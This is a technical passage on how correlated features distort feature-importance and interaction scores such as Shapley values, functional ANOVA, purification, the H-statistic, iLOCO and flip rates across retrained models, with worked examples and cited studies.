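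Owen and Prieur (2016) give the general result in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*. For f = b1·X1 + b2·X2, the pair term is −ρ·(b2·x1 + b1·x2). Model B, f = 1.9·X1, therefore has a pair term of −1.71·x2, an "interaction" between a feature it uses and one it doesn't. The variances of the terms also no longer sum to the variance of the output. Model A's three terms have variances of 3.61, 3.61 and 3.08, which sum to 10.3, while the output's variance is 3.8.

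*InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) keeps the conditional averages but classifies each interaction by the sign of the covariance between the group's term and the model's output. If the covariance is positive, the interaction is synergistic, meaning the features contribute more together than separately. If it is negative, the interaction is redundant, meaning the features repeat one another. Model A's pair term has a covariance of −0.9 × 3.8 = −3.42 with the output, so it is redundant. Unlike the variances of the terms, these covariances add up to the output's variance: 3.61 + 3.61 − 3.42 = 3.8.

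Shapley values hide this distinction because they divide each group's term equally among its members:

φ(j) = sum, over all groups S that contain j, of fS / |S|.

At (1, 1), each feature in model A has a conditional Shapley value of 1.9 − 1.8/2 = 1. A second model, f = 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2 + X1·X2 with independent features, has terms 0.5, 0.5 and +1 at that point, so each feature's value is again 0.5 + 1/2 = 1. The interaction is redundant in model A and synergistic in the second model, but the predictions and Shapley values are the same. Enouen and Liu prove that Shapley values are enough to answer every question about a class of models only if no model in the class has either type of interaction.

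As a practical test, they suggest training an additive model, which has only single-feature effects, and trusting SHAP if that model predicts as well as the original. On hourly bicycle-hire data, an additive model left 17.4% of the variance unexplained, and a model with some interactions left 6.2%. The hour matters differently on workdays and weekends, so the gap is good evidence of synergy. But the test can't detect redundancy. Model A passes perfectly because it is additive, even though its conditional pair term is large.

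This weakens their example of redundancy, in which altitude and soil type predict the kind of tree on a plot of land. Some soils occur only at certain altitudes, so the two features overlap. But an additive model classified 72.4% of plots correctly, while a model with interactions classified 82.2% correctly. Overlap alone would not produce that gap, because an additive model can represent a term such as −0.9·(x1 + x2) exactly. At least some of the eleven features must also interact in the ordinary sense.

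### A real interaction that looks like two curves

Correlation can also hide an interaction. Suppose the model is f = X1·X2. If the features are independent, the average output is zero at every value of X1, and the whole function is interaction. At ρ = 0.9, the average output given X1 = x1 is 0.9·x1², which plots as a U-shaped curve. Someone who saw only such plots might conclude that each feature has a curved effect of its own.

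That conclusion would be nearly right for prediction. The product x1·x2 equals (x1² + x2²)/2 − (x1 − x2)²/2. The last term is small when the features are almost equal, so one curve in each feature can replace most of the product.

To separate the curves from the interaction, we need a definition that keeps shared information and single-feature effects out of the pair term. Giles Hooker's 2007 version of functional ANOVA does this through hierarchical orthogonality, which requires each term to be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller subset of its own features. For a pair, f12 must average zero at every value of X1 and at every value of X2, where the averages are over combinations that actually occur. The effects f1 and f2 may still be correlated with each other.

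Model A's term −0.9·(x1 + x2) fails this condition, because it averages −1.71·x1 at a given x1. Only the split f1 = x1, f2 = x2 and f12 = 0 satisfies it. For model B, f1 is 1.9·x1 and the other two terms are zero.

For two features, or two groups of features, König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, prove that Hooker's pair term is what remains after subtracting the best additive approximation. They also work out the product of two correlated normal features exactly. The pure interaction is

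x1·x2 − [ρ/(1 + ρ²)]·(x1² + x2²) + ρ(1 − ρ²)/(1 + ρ²),

and its variance simplifies to (1 − ρ²)²/(1 + ρ²).

| ρ | Variance of X1·X2 | Variance of the pure interaction | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.45 | 36% |
| 0.9 | 1.81 | 0.02 | 1.1% |
| 0.99 | 1.98 | 0.0002 | 0.01% |

The formula is the same in every row, so what counts as an interaction depends on the input distribution as well as the model.

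This result also exposes a weakness in classifying interactions by the sign of a covariance. With conditional averages, the product's pair term at ρ = 0.9 has a covariance of 1 − 3ρ² = −1.43 with the output. Enouen and Liu's rule would call it redundant, even though the model does nothing but multiply its inputs. For two features, this covariance always equals the variance that the features explain together minus the sum of what each explains alone. König and colleagues show that this difference is the variance of the pure interaction minus a part due to dependence. Here that is 0.02 − 1.45, so the sign shows only which part is larger. (Enouen and Liu acknowledge that such covariances mix the two.)

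The two parts can even cancel out. König and colleagues give the example Y = X1 + X2 + √6·X1·X2 with ρ = 0.5. Each feature alone explains half the variance of Y, and together they explain all of it, as if Y were the sum of two independent features. But about 26% of the variance is pure interaction.

Features can also predict better together without interacting. In wine-quality data, König and colleagues found that residual sugar had a high LOCO score but predicted little by itself. Sugar makes wine denser, and sugar and density have opposite effects on quality, which mostly cancel out unless the model includes both features.

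### When do the terms exist, and can anyone compute them?

When inputs are correlated, the variances of Hooker's terms need not sum to the model's variance, as they would under independence. In model A, f1 and f2 each have variance 1, but the total is 3.8. The remaining 1.8 is twice their covariance. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) reports the variance and covariance parts separately, giving each feature a structural contribution of 1 and a correlative contribution of 0.9.

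Adding a feature's variance and covariance terms can give a negative importance. For f = X1 + 0.5·X2 with ρ = −0.9, X2 gets 0.25 − 0.45 = −0.2. Owen and Prieur object that X2 would then rank below a feature that the model ignores. They prefer to split the variance among the features using Shapley values, which are never negative here, but this again combines the effects of interaction and dependence.

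The split is also unique only under certain conditions. If X2 is an exact copy of X1, for instance, nothing determines how to divide a function of their common value between them. *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) requires the joint density of the features to be at least some fixed fraction of their density under independence. Owen and Prieur point out that correlated normal features violate this requirement. At ρ = 0.9, the density at (2, −2) is less than 10⁻¹⁵ of what it would be under independence, and the ratio keeps falling farther out in that direction.

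Il Idrissi and colleagues prove uniqueness under milder conditions. For two features, the main condition is that the correlation between any function of X1 and any function of X2 must not exceed some limit below 1. For normal features this limit is |ρ|, so the running example meets the condition. They also prove that the conditional-average formula gives the same terms as their split only when the inputs are independent.

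Computing the terms is harder than defining them. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) describes this as an open problem in general, and uses an algorithm called TreeHFD that estimates the terms for ensembles of trees. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, found an explicit set of building blocks for continuous features. For a pair, each block is

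(a polynomial in x1) × (a polynomial in x2) / (the joint density of X1 and X2),

where each polynomial averages zero over the interval from −1 to 1. To check hierarchical orthogonality, multiply the block by any function of x1 and average over the data. Averaging multiplies by the density, which cancels the denominator. The polynomial in x2 then integrates to zero, whatever the function of x1 was. Finding the terms becomes a matter of estimating one coefficient for each block.

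The proof assumes that the features lie in a bounded box and that their joint density has an upper limit and a lower limit above zero. It therefore does not cover data with impossible combinations, such as pregnant men, or the running example, whose features are unbounded. Cutting off the normal features at ±2 would satisfy the assumption but would not help much, because at ρ = 0.9 dividing by the density would make a block's weight about 10¹⁷ times as large at the corner (2, −2) as at the centre. Ferrere and colleagues present their estimator as a proof of concept and leave its statistical accuracy to later work. On six real datasets, single-feature and pair terms reproduced at least 85% of the variance of the models' predictions.

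### Purification

Lengerich and colleagues developed a simpler method for models made of trees. Such a model divides each feature into intervals, so its pair term is a table with one cell for each combination of intervals. Purification moves everything it can out of this table and into the single-feature effects:

1. Find the average of each row, weighting the cells by how common they are in the data. Subtract it from the row and add it to the effect of that row's feature.
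2. Do the same for each column.
3. Repeat until every row and column averages zero, then move the averages of the single-feature effects into the constant.

The predictions never change, because anything subtracted from one term is added to another. With more than two features, the method starts with the largest groups of features and works down to the smaller ones.

The steps need repeating because fixing the columns disturbs the rows when features are correlated. Suppose X1 and X2 are each +1 or −1 and match in 95% of cases, so ρ = 0.9, and the model has stored all of X1 + X2 in the pair table. The correct result is an effect of 1 for each feature.

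| Passes completed | Effect of X1 | Effect of X2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 1.39 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 1.14 | 0.88 |
| 23 | 1.01 | 0.99 |

After one pass, X1 seems ten times as important as X2 only because the procedure started with the rows. Starting with the columns would reverse their roles. Stopping too early can therefore make one feature look dominant in a model that treats both equally.

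Lengerich and colleagues state a theorem that the amount left to move at least halves at each step. In this example it falls by only 19% per full pass, so the theorem cannot hold for strongly correlated features. In the paper's simulations, nearly everything moved in the first step, but the cells had equal or random weights, unlike those of two closely correlated features. The final result is still correct if the procedure runs until it converges.

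Purification can greatly change an explanation. Lengerich and colleagues trained models to imitate COMPAS, a system that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Many of the single-feature effects that XGBoost learned directly had the opposite sign in a purified XGBoost model with pair terms. An auditor could have concluded that a characteristic lowered the risk score when its purified effect raised it, or the reverse. In a model of California house prices, the unpurified term for latitude and longitude put the most expensive homes in the Pacific Ocean, but the purified term did not.

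How much of an effect counts as an interaction depends on how the cells are weighted. Lengerich and colleagues compared equal weights, weights from the data, and a mixture of the two, and the purified effects sometimes differed sharply. Equal weights treat the features as independent, so they would leave all of X1·X2 in the pair term over a range centred on zero. Weights from strongly correlated data would move most of it into the two single-feature curves.

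### The H-statistic and the Shapley interaction index

Two common interaction scores also depend on the assumed distribution. Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu introduced the H-statistic in 2008. It uses partial dependence, written PD, which is the model's average output at fixed values of some features, with the others filled in as in the marginal Shapley value. After shifting each PD function to average zero, the score for features j and k is

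H² = sum of [PDjk − PDj − PDk]² / sum of PDjk²,

where both sums run over the cases in the data. H is 0 if the two features contribute only separate effects, and 1 if their whole joint effect is interaction.

Partial dependence does not account for the correlation between features, so H is correctly 0 for models A and B. For X1·X2, H is 1 at every value of ρ. Correlation can still change H, though, because its sums run over the observed pairs of values. For f = X1 − X2 + 0.3·X1·X2, H is 0.21 when the features are independent and 0.67 when ρ = 0.9. It rises because X1 and −X2 mostly cancel in the correlated data, which makes the denominator small.

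The pairwise Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens proposed in 1999, measures how much more two features add together than separately. With M and v(S) defined as for Shapley values, it is

I(j, k) = sum, over all sets S without j and k, of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 2)! / (M − 1)! ] × [ v(S with both) − v(S with j) − v(S with k) + v(S) ].

Enouen and Liu write the same index in terms of functional ANOVA, as the sum of fS/(|S| − 1) over every group S that contains both features. A three-way interaction therefore adds half its value to each of its three pairs, so a pair can have a high score even when its own two-way term is zero.

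The index accepts any v, so the analyst's choice of v determines which distribution it uses. For model A at (1, 1), the marginal version gives 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, and the conditional version gives 2 − 1.9 − 1.9 + 0 = −1.8. The next table shows how much the pair terms vary across cases at ρ = 0.9.

| Variance of the pair term | Model A | Model B | X1·X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley interaction | 0 | 0 | 1.81 |
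| Conditional Shapley interaction | 3.08 | 2.92 | 1.19 |
| Hooker's version of functional ANOVA | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |

The conditional index gives models A and B, which have no interaction, larger scores than the model that multiplies its inputs. The other two methods agree about A and B but differ ninetyfold on the product model (1.81 versus 0.02). The larger score is relevant to an engineer who can set X1 and X2 separately, because the effect of changing one input depends entirely on the other. An analyst who wants to know whether an additive model would predict almost as well on similar data would use the smaller score.

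## Why can one feature appear in many interaction terms?

Sometimes one feature appears in most of the top-ranked pairs in an interaction list. A feature with many interaction partners is called a hub. A hub sometimes changes the effect of every feature it is paired with, but a model can also have a hub when each partner truly interacts with a feature other than the hub, or with none.

### One modifier in place of three

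Suppose the predictable part of an outcome is

A1·B + A2·C + A3·E.

All six features are standard normal. The three A's have a correlation of 0.9 with one another, and B, C and E are independent of everything else. The A's might be soil moisture at three depths, and B, C and E the doses of three fertilizers, where each fertilizer's effect depends on the moisture at a different depth. The three products each have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, so the total variance is 3.

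Now suppose that training has kept A1 and dropped A2 and A3, as it may when features are close substitutes. The best guess at A2 or A3 from A1 is 0.9·A1, so the best remaining model is

A1·B + 0.9·A1·C + 0.9·A1·E.

The model's error on the second term is (A2 − 0.9·A1)·C, whose average square is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. Its error on the third term has the same average square, so the model captures 3 − 0.38 = 2.62 of the total variance of 3, or 87%. It uses A1 in all three pairs, although the true function has a different A in each. The pairs A1 with C and A1 with E are proxy interactions, which a model learns on a feature correlated with the one that truly interacts.

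Adding more pairs of this kind makes the hub feature, A1, look more important, while the model loses little additional variance. With n pairs, the model keeps a share (1 + (n − 1)ρ²)/n of the variance. For ten pairs at ρ = 0.9, it keeps 83%, and A1 appears in all ten.

The substitution also changes the explanations of single predictions. The next table gives the Shapley values when all six inputs equal 1.

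| Feature | True function, marginal | A1-only model, marginal | A1-only model, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.32 |
| A2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.22 |
| A3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.22 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| E | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Prediction | 3 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

Shapley values divide each pair term equally between its two features, so A1's marginal value is (1 + 0.9 + 0.9)/2 = 1.4, or half of the prediction. In the true function, A1's share is a sixth.

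The conditional version removes A1's dominance but moves much of its credit to B, C and E. In three quarters of the orders, at least one of the A's is revealed before B. The expected value of A1 is then already at least 0.9, so revealing B adds nearly the whole term.

Few models trained on enough data would drop A2 and A3 completely. With noise of variance 1, the A1-only model has a mean squared error of 1.38, compared with 1.00 for the true function, a difference that would be easy to detect on a large test set. Partial substitution adds much less error. Moving a weight δ from A2·C to A1·C adds 0.2·δ², the same as for X1 and X2, so moving a tenth of the weight adds only 0.002. Small proxy interactions should therefore be common even in accurate models.

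### Proxies in trained models

*Beyond Interaction Scores* (Gao and Sun, 2026) tests how often this happens using a method called LENS, which trains two models with the same algorithm on separate parts of the data. For each pair of features, LENS sets the two features to a grid of values, averages the first model's predictions over real cases, and subtracts the row and column averages from the resulting table. The remainder is the pair's interaction pattern, and its root-mean-square size is the pair's strength. LENS then measures how much of this pattern the second model reproduces. It keeps the pair only if the reproduced amount is at least a quarter of the pair's own strength, a quarter of the typical pair's strength, and 2% of the spread of the predictions, by a statistically significant margin.

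In one of their designs, the outcome contained the product x0·x1 and some small single-feature effects. The data also included x2, a noisy copy of x0, and x3, a noisy copy of x1, each correlated at 0.9 with its original. Three other pairs could therefore act as proxies for x0·x1. The products x0·x3 and x2·x1 each have a correlation of 0.9 with x0·x1, and x2·x3 has a correlation of 0.81.

With boosted trees and 50 features, LENS returned the true pair and two proxies, presumably the two that share a feature with the true pair, in 19 of 20 runs. With a neural network, it returned the true pair alone in 56 of 60 runs. The boosted trees' proxies had about a seventh of the true pair's strength. By the arithmetic above, moving a seventh of the weight to a proxy adds about 0.004 to the error, so training does little to prevent it.

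The contrast between trees and networks depends partly on the threshold. When Gao and Sun lowered the 2% floor to 1%, the network's lists grew to 2.4 pairs on average with 50 features, so the network did have proxies that were too weak to pass the 2% floor. A threshold on strength cannot separate strong proxies from weak true interactions. Raising the floor to 10% removed nearly all of the boosted trees' proxies, but on a set of benchmark functions it also removed 84% of the true interactions that LENS is meant to find.

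Correlation was much more likely to duplicate a true interaction than to produce one where none existed. In a 50-feature design with correlated copies but no interactions, LENS returned a pair in one of 20 runs with boosted trees and three of 20 with the network. DIAMOND, which compares each feature with an artificial copy that carries no signal, returned pairs in 18 of 20 runs on the same design.

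The proxies seem to come from training, not from how LENS measures interactions. *SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026) tested a different method directly on a known function, without training a model. The function had a true hub, X1, which interacted with five other features. A sixth feature, X7, had no effect but correlated with X1 at about 0.85. The method moves X1 slightly while holding the other features fixed, and checks whether the effect on the output varies with each of them. It flagged the five true partners and left out X7.

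Interactions are harder to judge in trained models. When Heiß and colleagues applied the method to a boosted-tree model of electricity use in a Moroccan city, it found that all six other features interacted with solar radiation, and even the weakest interaction had a p-value of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. They advise treating the p-values as a rough guide, because a model's outputs lack the random noise that the test assumes. Slight unevenness in the trees could therefore look highly significant. They also tested only pairs that included radiation, so it had to appear in every interaction they found.

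### Hubs without a substitute

A feature with a strong effect of its own can appear in many interaction terms even if it is not correlated with any other feature. This is because a pair term can represent a curve in one feature by repeating the same values at every level of the other. Suppose a model's single-feature effects miss part of a curve in X1, and the missing part has variance 0.05. Any pair term containing X1 can then reduce the error by about 0.05. With 50 features, 49 pairs containing X1 would rank above a true interaction with variance 0.04.

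FAST, a method for choosing which pair terms to add to an additive model, can have this problem because it ranks pairs by how much they reduce the remaining error. Gao and Sun ran it on data with 50 independent features and three true interactions. Three other features had only single-feature effects (a sine curve, a square and a straight line). FAST found all three interactions, but it chose the maximum of 20 pairs in every run, and about 17 of them were false. Of the false pairs, 83% contained one of these three features, compared with about 12% if the false pairs had been random. Each of the three appeared in four or five false pairs on average.

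FAST chose the length of its list by the error on held-out data. This did not keep out pair terms that capture a missing curve, because they do improve the predictions. Purification, described in the previous section, would move the curve out of the pair term, but only after the pair was on the list.

Correlation can also make a curved effect of one feature look like an interaction. At ρ = 0.9, the product X1·X2 accounts for 90% of the variance of X1². A regression with products but no squares would therefore show a strong "interaction" between X1 and a close correlate, even if the truth is a curve in X1 alone. Which correlate appears in the product may depend on chance.

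Decision trees can turn additive effects into interactions because of the order of their splits. Gao and Sun give an example with two independent features that each equal −1 or 1, and a true function a·x1 + b·x2. Suppose a tree splits on x1 first and then on x2 only where x1 = 1. Its output is −a on one side and a + b·x2 on the other, which is the same as

a·x1 + (b/2)·x2 + (b/2)·x1·x2.

When a tree splits on x1 and then on x2 in only one branch, half of x2's effect becomes an interaction with x1. If most trees in a model split first on the same dominant feature and then on various others in only one branch, the dominant feature gets a small interaction with each of them. Later boosted trees can add the missing splits and cancel these interactions, but training may stop before they do. The algorithm also tends to make the same splits on new data, so the interactions can reappear in a replication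 test.

Some hubs come only from the scoring method. Take ten features with correlations of 0.9 between every pair, and a model f = 1.9·X1 that ignores the other nine. With the conditional averages from the previous section, the pair term for X1 and any other feature xk is −1.71·xk, with a variance of 2.92. For two features that the model ignores, the pair term is −0.81·(xj + xk), with a variance of 2.49. The nine pairs that contain X1 therefore rank highest among the 45 pairs, although the model has no interactions. All nine are redundant terms, and they disappear if the scores use marginal averages.

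### Real hubs and iterative random forests

A hub can also be real. In biology, where interest in such features is strong, one protein may control how many others act. *Iterative Random Forests to discover predictive and stable high-order interactions* (Basu, Kumbier and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for finding groups of interacting features in this kind of data. The method grows a random forest, then several more in turn, each time making features with high importance scores more likely to be available at each split. It then looks for sets of features that often occur together on the path from the top of a tree to a final group. A set's stability score is the share of resampled datasets in which the method finds it.

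They used the method to predict which of 7,809 stretches of fruit-fly DNA act as enhancers, which switch genes on in the early embryo. The method found 20 pairs of DNA-binding proteins with stability scores above 0.5. These pairs involve only eight proteins, which could form 28 pairs. Giant and Twist each appear with all seven of the others, and Zelda appears with six.

The evidence that Zelda is a real hub is fairly good. Earlier studies support 16 of the 20 pairs, including all six that involve Zelda. Basu and colleagues found that Zelda alone rarely coincides with an active enhancer, but often does when other proteins are also present. Fewer than 10% of the DNA stretches were active when binding by the protein Krüppel was below its median, regardless of the levels of Zelda and Giant. The share reached 60% when all three were high.

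The list of pairs is weaker evidence by itself, because it is based on which features share a path in the trees, and features with strong separate effects often do so without interacting. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not distinguish additive from non-additive combinations. The earlier studies do not settle which kind a pair is either, because a study counts as support if it found that one protein regulates the other's gene, or that joint binding goes with higher activity of some other gene.

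Their simulations also show how the method builds its lists of interactions around features with strong individual effects. In one, the outcome depended on whether an odd number of eight features exceeded a threshold, and the data included 92 irrelevant features. The features that were most informative individually entered the trees first, and the others became useful only further down. The researchers also mixed this rule with a second rule on four other features. When one rule's features were clearly more informative individually, the method failed to recover the other rule. A list of interactions around one strong feature may therefore omit interactions among other features.

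Correlation made the lists worse. When features within blocks of ten had correlations of 0.75, the forests more often used irrelevant features in place of relevant ones. The method recovered the full set of eight only in its fifth round, and it also returned many more false sets. A correlation of 0.25 changed the results little.

### Scores that hide a hub

The choice of score can also make a hub vanish. If M is the variance of the two single-feature effects together and Δ is the variance of the interaction, both computed on a grid that treats the features as independent, the H-statistic becomes

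H² = Δ/(M + Δ).

A strong single-feature effect increases M, which lowers H² for every pair that contains the feature. Suppose we add 3·A1 to the A1-only model. The interaction between A1 and B still has variance 1, but its H² falls from 1 to 1/(9 + 1) = 0.1. For the other two pairs, H² falls to 0.08. If the model also contains a negligible product of two otherwise unused features, such as 0.01·D·F, the pair D and F has H² = 1 and ranks first.

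This happens in trained models too. On twelve functions with known interactions, Gao and Sun measured the share of true pairs that each score ranked in the top 15, using the same boosted trees for both. The share was 48% for H² and 88% for the interaction variance Δ alone. In one run with ten true pairs, Δ put all ten at the top, but H² put only five in the top 15. The other ten pairs in the H² top 15 were pairs of irrelevant features whose interactions were at least ten thousand times weaker than the weakest true one.

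A feature that dominates a list based on Δ can therefore be absent from a list based on H². Its absence does not indicate whether the hub is real, because the denominator of H² lowers the scores of both true interactions and proxies.

### Negative scores for redundant pairs

One recent score gives interacting pairs and redundant pairs opposite signs. Little, Zheng and Allen (2025), in *iLOCO*, extend LOCO from single features to pairs:

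iLOCO(j, k) = LOCO(j) + LOCO(k) − LOCO(j and k together),

where the last term is the rise in error after retraining without either feature. If two independent features matter only through their product, removing either one loses the whole product, and removing both loses it only once. The score is then positive. If two features are substitutes, removing either one costs little but removing both costs a lot, so the score is negative.

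For X1 and X2 in the running example, the iLOCO score is 0.19 + 0.19 − 3.8 = −3.42. Little and colleagues tested this use on an additive outcome with two important features whose correlation was 0.3 or 0.9. As the features' effects grew, the pair reliably had the most negative iLOCO score, while LOCO often did not rank the two features highest.

The score works less well when a correlated group has more than two members. Take the three A's again, and suppose the learner can use them all and recovers the true function. Without A1, it can estimate A1 from A2 and A3 with an error variance of only 0.15, so LOCO for A1 is 0.15. The pair scores are as follows:

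| Pair | Role | iLOCO |
|---|---|---|
| A1 and B | True interaction | 0.15 |
| A2 and B | Possible proxy | 0 |
| A1 and A2 | Substitutes | −0.09 |

The proxy's score of zero is correct, but the true interaction would score 1 if the A's were uncorrelated. The redundant pair's score is only slightly negative because A3 can still replace both A1 and A2. With ten near-copies, removing any two would have almost no effect, and the pair's score would be almost zero.

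Small scores are also hard to tell from zero because each score combines the errors of four separately trained models, which differ by chance. In Gao and Sun's design with three true interactions among 50 features, a version of iLOCO that retrains the model for every pair returned an average of 399 pairs, about 98% of them false.

### Checking a recurring feature

To test whether A1 is a hub only because it replaces A2 and A3, an analyst can retrain the model without A1, put A2 in its place, or repeat the analysis on new data. The next table shows how much the first two checks would change the mean squared error, given unlimited data and a learner that keeps only one of the A's. In the last column, the A's are three equally noisy measurements of a hidden quantity U, and the outcome depends on U·(B + C + E).

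| Check | A1 stands in for A2 and A3 | A1 truly modifies B, C and E | A hidden U modifies B, C and E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain without A1 | 0 | +0.57 | 0 |
| Put A2's values into the trained model in place of A1's | +0.02 | +0.60 | 0 |
| Refit with A2·C in place of A1·C | −0.19 | +0.19 | 0 |

If the error rises a lot after retraining without A1, the other features cannot replace A1. The new interaction list is much less informative, because the learner would probably pair A2 with B, C and E whether A1 was a true hub or a stand-in. These new pairings therefore do not show that A1's interactions were an artefact.

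A small rise in error does not show whether a feature is a true hub. At ρ = 0.99, retraining without a true hub would raise the error by only 0.06, because A2 would replace it almost perfectly. This is the usual weakness of LOCO with correlated features, and it can be severe in small samples. *Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling* (Liu and Zheng, 2026) reports a simulation with 200 cases and 500 features in which LOCO scores from split data could hardly distinguish half of the useful features from noise. Liu and Zheng suggest that correlation and the data lost to splitting may both have contributed.

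A2's values can replace A1's in the trained model without retraining if the two features are on the same scale. If the error barely changes, A1 has no special role. But this check cannot distinguish three separate modifiers from one hidden modifier, U, because the error barely changes in either case. An analyst who concluded that there was no hub would be wrong if U existed.

Replacing A1 in one term at a time distinguishes all three cases, but it requires a model with explicit terms and a good idea of which partners to try. The differences are also small. With noise of variance 1 and 100 test cases, the measured difference of 0.19 would shift by about 0.1 by chance. An analyst who tried ten partners in each of ten terms would make a hundred comparisons, and some replacements would look better by luck.

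Fresh data can reveal patterns that a model learned from noise. Gao and Sun applied LENS to 678,013 French motor insurance policies with nine features. Vehicle age appeared in several strong pairs, and its pair with region was the fourth strongest of 36 on average. Across five splits of the data, however, a second model never reproduced more than 21% of that pair's pattern. Both models had learned regional corrections for new cars, but these mostly disagreed. For vehicle age and brand, the second model reproduced 90% of the pattern on average.

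The 19 runs with boosted trees show that a proxy can pass this test. The same algorithm may make the same substitution each time. A true interaction can also fail the test. If the first model uses only A1 and the second uses only A2, the second will show no interaction between A1 and B, even though that interaction is real.

Even when a hub replicates, its cause can remain unclear. In data on 30,000 credit-card holders with 23 features, LENS kept 16 different pairs over five splits, and the latest month's repayment status was in eight of them. A given feature would be in one or two by chance. Only one pair, repayment status with the latest bill, was kept in every split. The latest repayment status may actually change the effect of many other features. But it probably overlaps with the repayment status for earlier months, which is also in the data, and a strong feature that trees split on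 early could produce the same pattern.

Gao and Sun suggest training the second model with a different algorithm, such as a neural network to check boosted trees. They have not tested this, but they expect it to remove proxies that only one algorithm learns, as well as true interactions that only one algorithm can represent.

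## Does the same feature stay on top when the model is retrained?

Model B, f = 1.9·X1, is exactly as accurate as f = 1.9·X2. If one training run produced the first model and the next produced the second, all the permutation importance would move from X1 to X2. Whether this happens in practice depends on how much importance varies among models that predict about equally well, and on how often retraining switches between them.

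### The range of importance across good models

Fisher and colleagues proposed model class reliance, which is the range from the lowest to the highest importance that a feature has in any model in the Rashomon set. They divide the error after shuffling by the original error, but subtracting one from the other, as in permutation importance, works in a similar way. Dong and Rudin (2019), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, give a formula for linear models. For b1·X1 + b2·X2 in the running example, the permutation importance of X1 is

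2·b1·(1.9 − 0.9·b2).

This gives 2 for model A and 7.22 for model B, as before. Over the Rashomon set with ε = 0.2, the value ranges from about 0 to 7.6. X2 has the same range, so a good model can rely on either feature almost entirely or not at all.

Fisher and colleagues used the method to study COMPAS, whose formula is secret. They trained flexible models to predict its scores from criminal records in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that race, sex and their possible stand-ins were probably not the dominant factors. This conclusion assumes that at least one of the good models relies on these features as much as COMPAS does, and nobody outside the company can check that assumption.

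Two separate ranges don't show which combinations of scores can occur together. Dong and Rudin therefore plot the importance of all features at once, with one point for each good model, and call the result a variable importance cloud. These are some points from the cloud for X1 and X2:

| Weight on X1 | Weight on X2 | Importance of X1 | Importance of X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 7.60 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 4.35 | 0.55 |
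| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.55 | 4.35 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 7.60 |

Either feature can score zero in a good model, but not both. The cloud's downward slope indicates that the features are substitutes. Dong and Rudin illustrate this with an imagined population in which past offending predicts reoffending regardless of race or age, but young or black people are more likely to be convicted. Good models could then rely mainly on race, on age or on criminal record. Race would matter only in models that made less use of the other two, so one model's reliance on race would not show that reoffending depends on race.

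The range can also change from one dataset to another. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) reports that existing importance measures computed over a Rashomon set are unstable.

### Faithful, stable and complete

Caraker and colleagues ask what such reversals mean for a ranking of features. They define three properties:

- A ranking is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first one more importance.
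- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

Their theorem is that no ranking can have all three properties if two models in the class rank some pair of features in opposite orders. Take B and its mirror image:

1. A complete ranking has to put one of the two features first. Suppose it puts X1 above X2.
2. If the ranking is stable, X1 is also above X2 for the mirror image.
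3. The mirror image gives X2 more importance, so a faithful ranking has to put X2 above X1 there. This contradicts step 2.
4. If the ranking puts X2 first instead, the same contradiction arises with B.

Lean has checked the whole proof, which assumes only that two such models exist. The proof is very short, and most of its content is in that assumption. An analyst can avoid the contradiction by giving each model its own ranking or by leaving the pair tied, which is roughly the result of averaging over many models.

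Caraker and colleagues show that the assumption holds whenever two features play identical roles in the data. If a model gives them unequal scores, swapping its two inputs produces another model with the same expected error but with the scores reversed. If the training procedure also treats the two features alike, each order is equally likely.

The swapping argument doesn't depend on correlation, although they list zero correlation as a way to avoid the problem. If X1 and X2 were independent with equal effects, sampling noise would still put one slightly ahead, and a new sample would reverse the order half the time. Correlation makes the reversals larger by widening the typical gap between the fitted weights, and it also lets features with somewhat different effects swap ranks.

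The flip rate therefore doesn't measure dominance. Two features with nearly equal scores can swap places constantly although neither dominates, and a lasso that always keeps the same member of a correlated group has a flip rate of zero even though that feature dominates.

### Flip rates and a test for them

Let D be the importance of one feature minus that of another in a single retrained model. Over many retrained models, D has an average μ and a standard deviation σ. If D follows a bell curve, the share of models that reverse the average order is

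p = Φ(−|μ|/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Two models disagree when exactly one of them reverses the average order, so the flip rate is 2p(1 − p). When the gap μ equals the noise σ, p is 16% and the flip rate is 27%.

Caraker and colleagues use "flip rate" for both p and 2p(1 − p). The two agree at 50%, but a p of 10% corresponds to a flip rate of 18%. They compared the formula for p with results for 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets:

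| Gap divided by noise | Pairs | Observed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 674 | 18.0% | 40.1% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 261 | 22.9% | 22.7% |
| 1 to 1.28 | 99 | 15.1% | 12.7% |
| 1.28 to 1.96 | 63 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 1.96 to 3 | 115 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 3 or more | 113 | 0% | 0% |

The formula works well except in the first row, which contains half of the pairs. In that row, it predicts more than twice the observed rate.

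To test a pair, they retrain the model M times and calculate

Z = |average of D| / (s/√M),

where s is the standard deviation of D among the M models. They call the pair unstable if Z is below 1.96, and suggest starting with five models.

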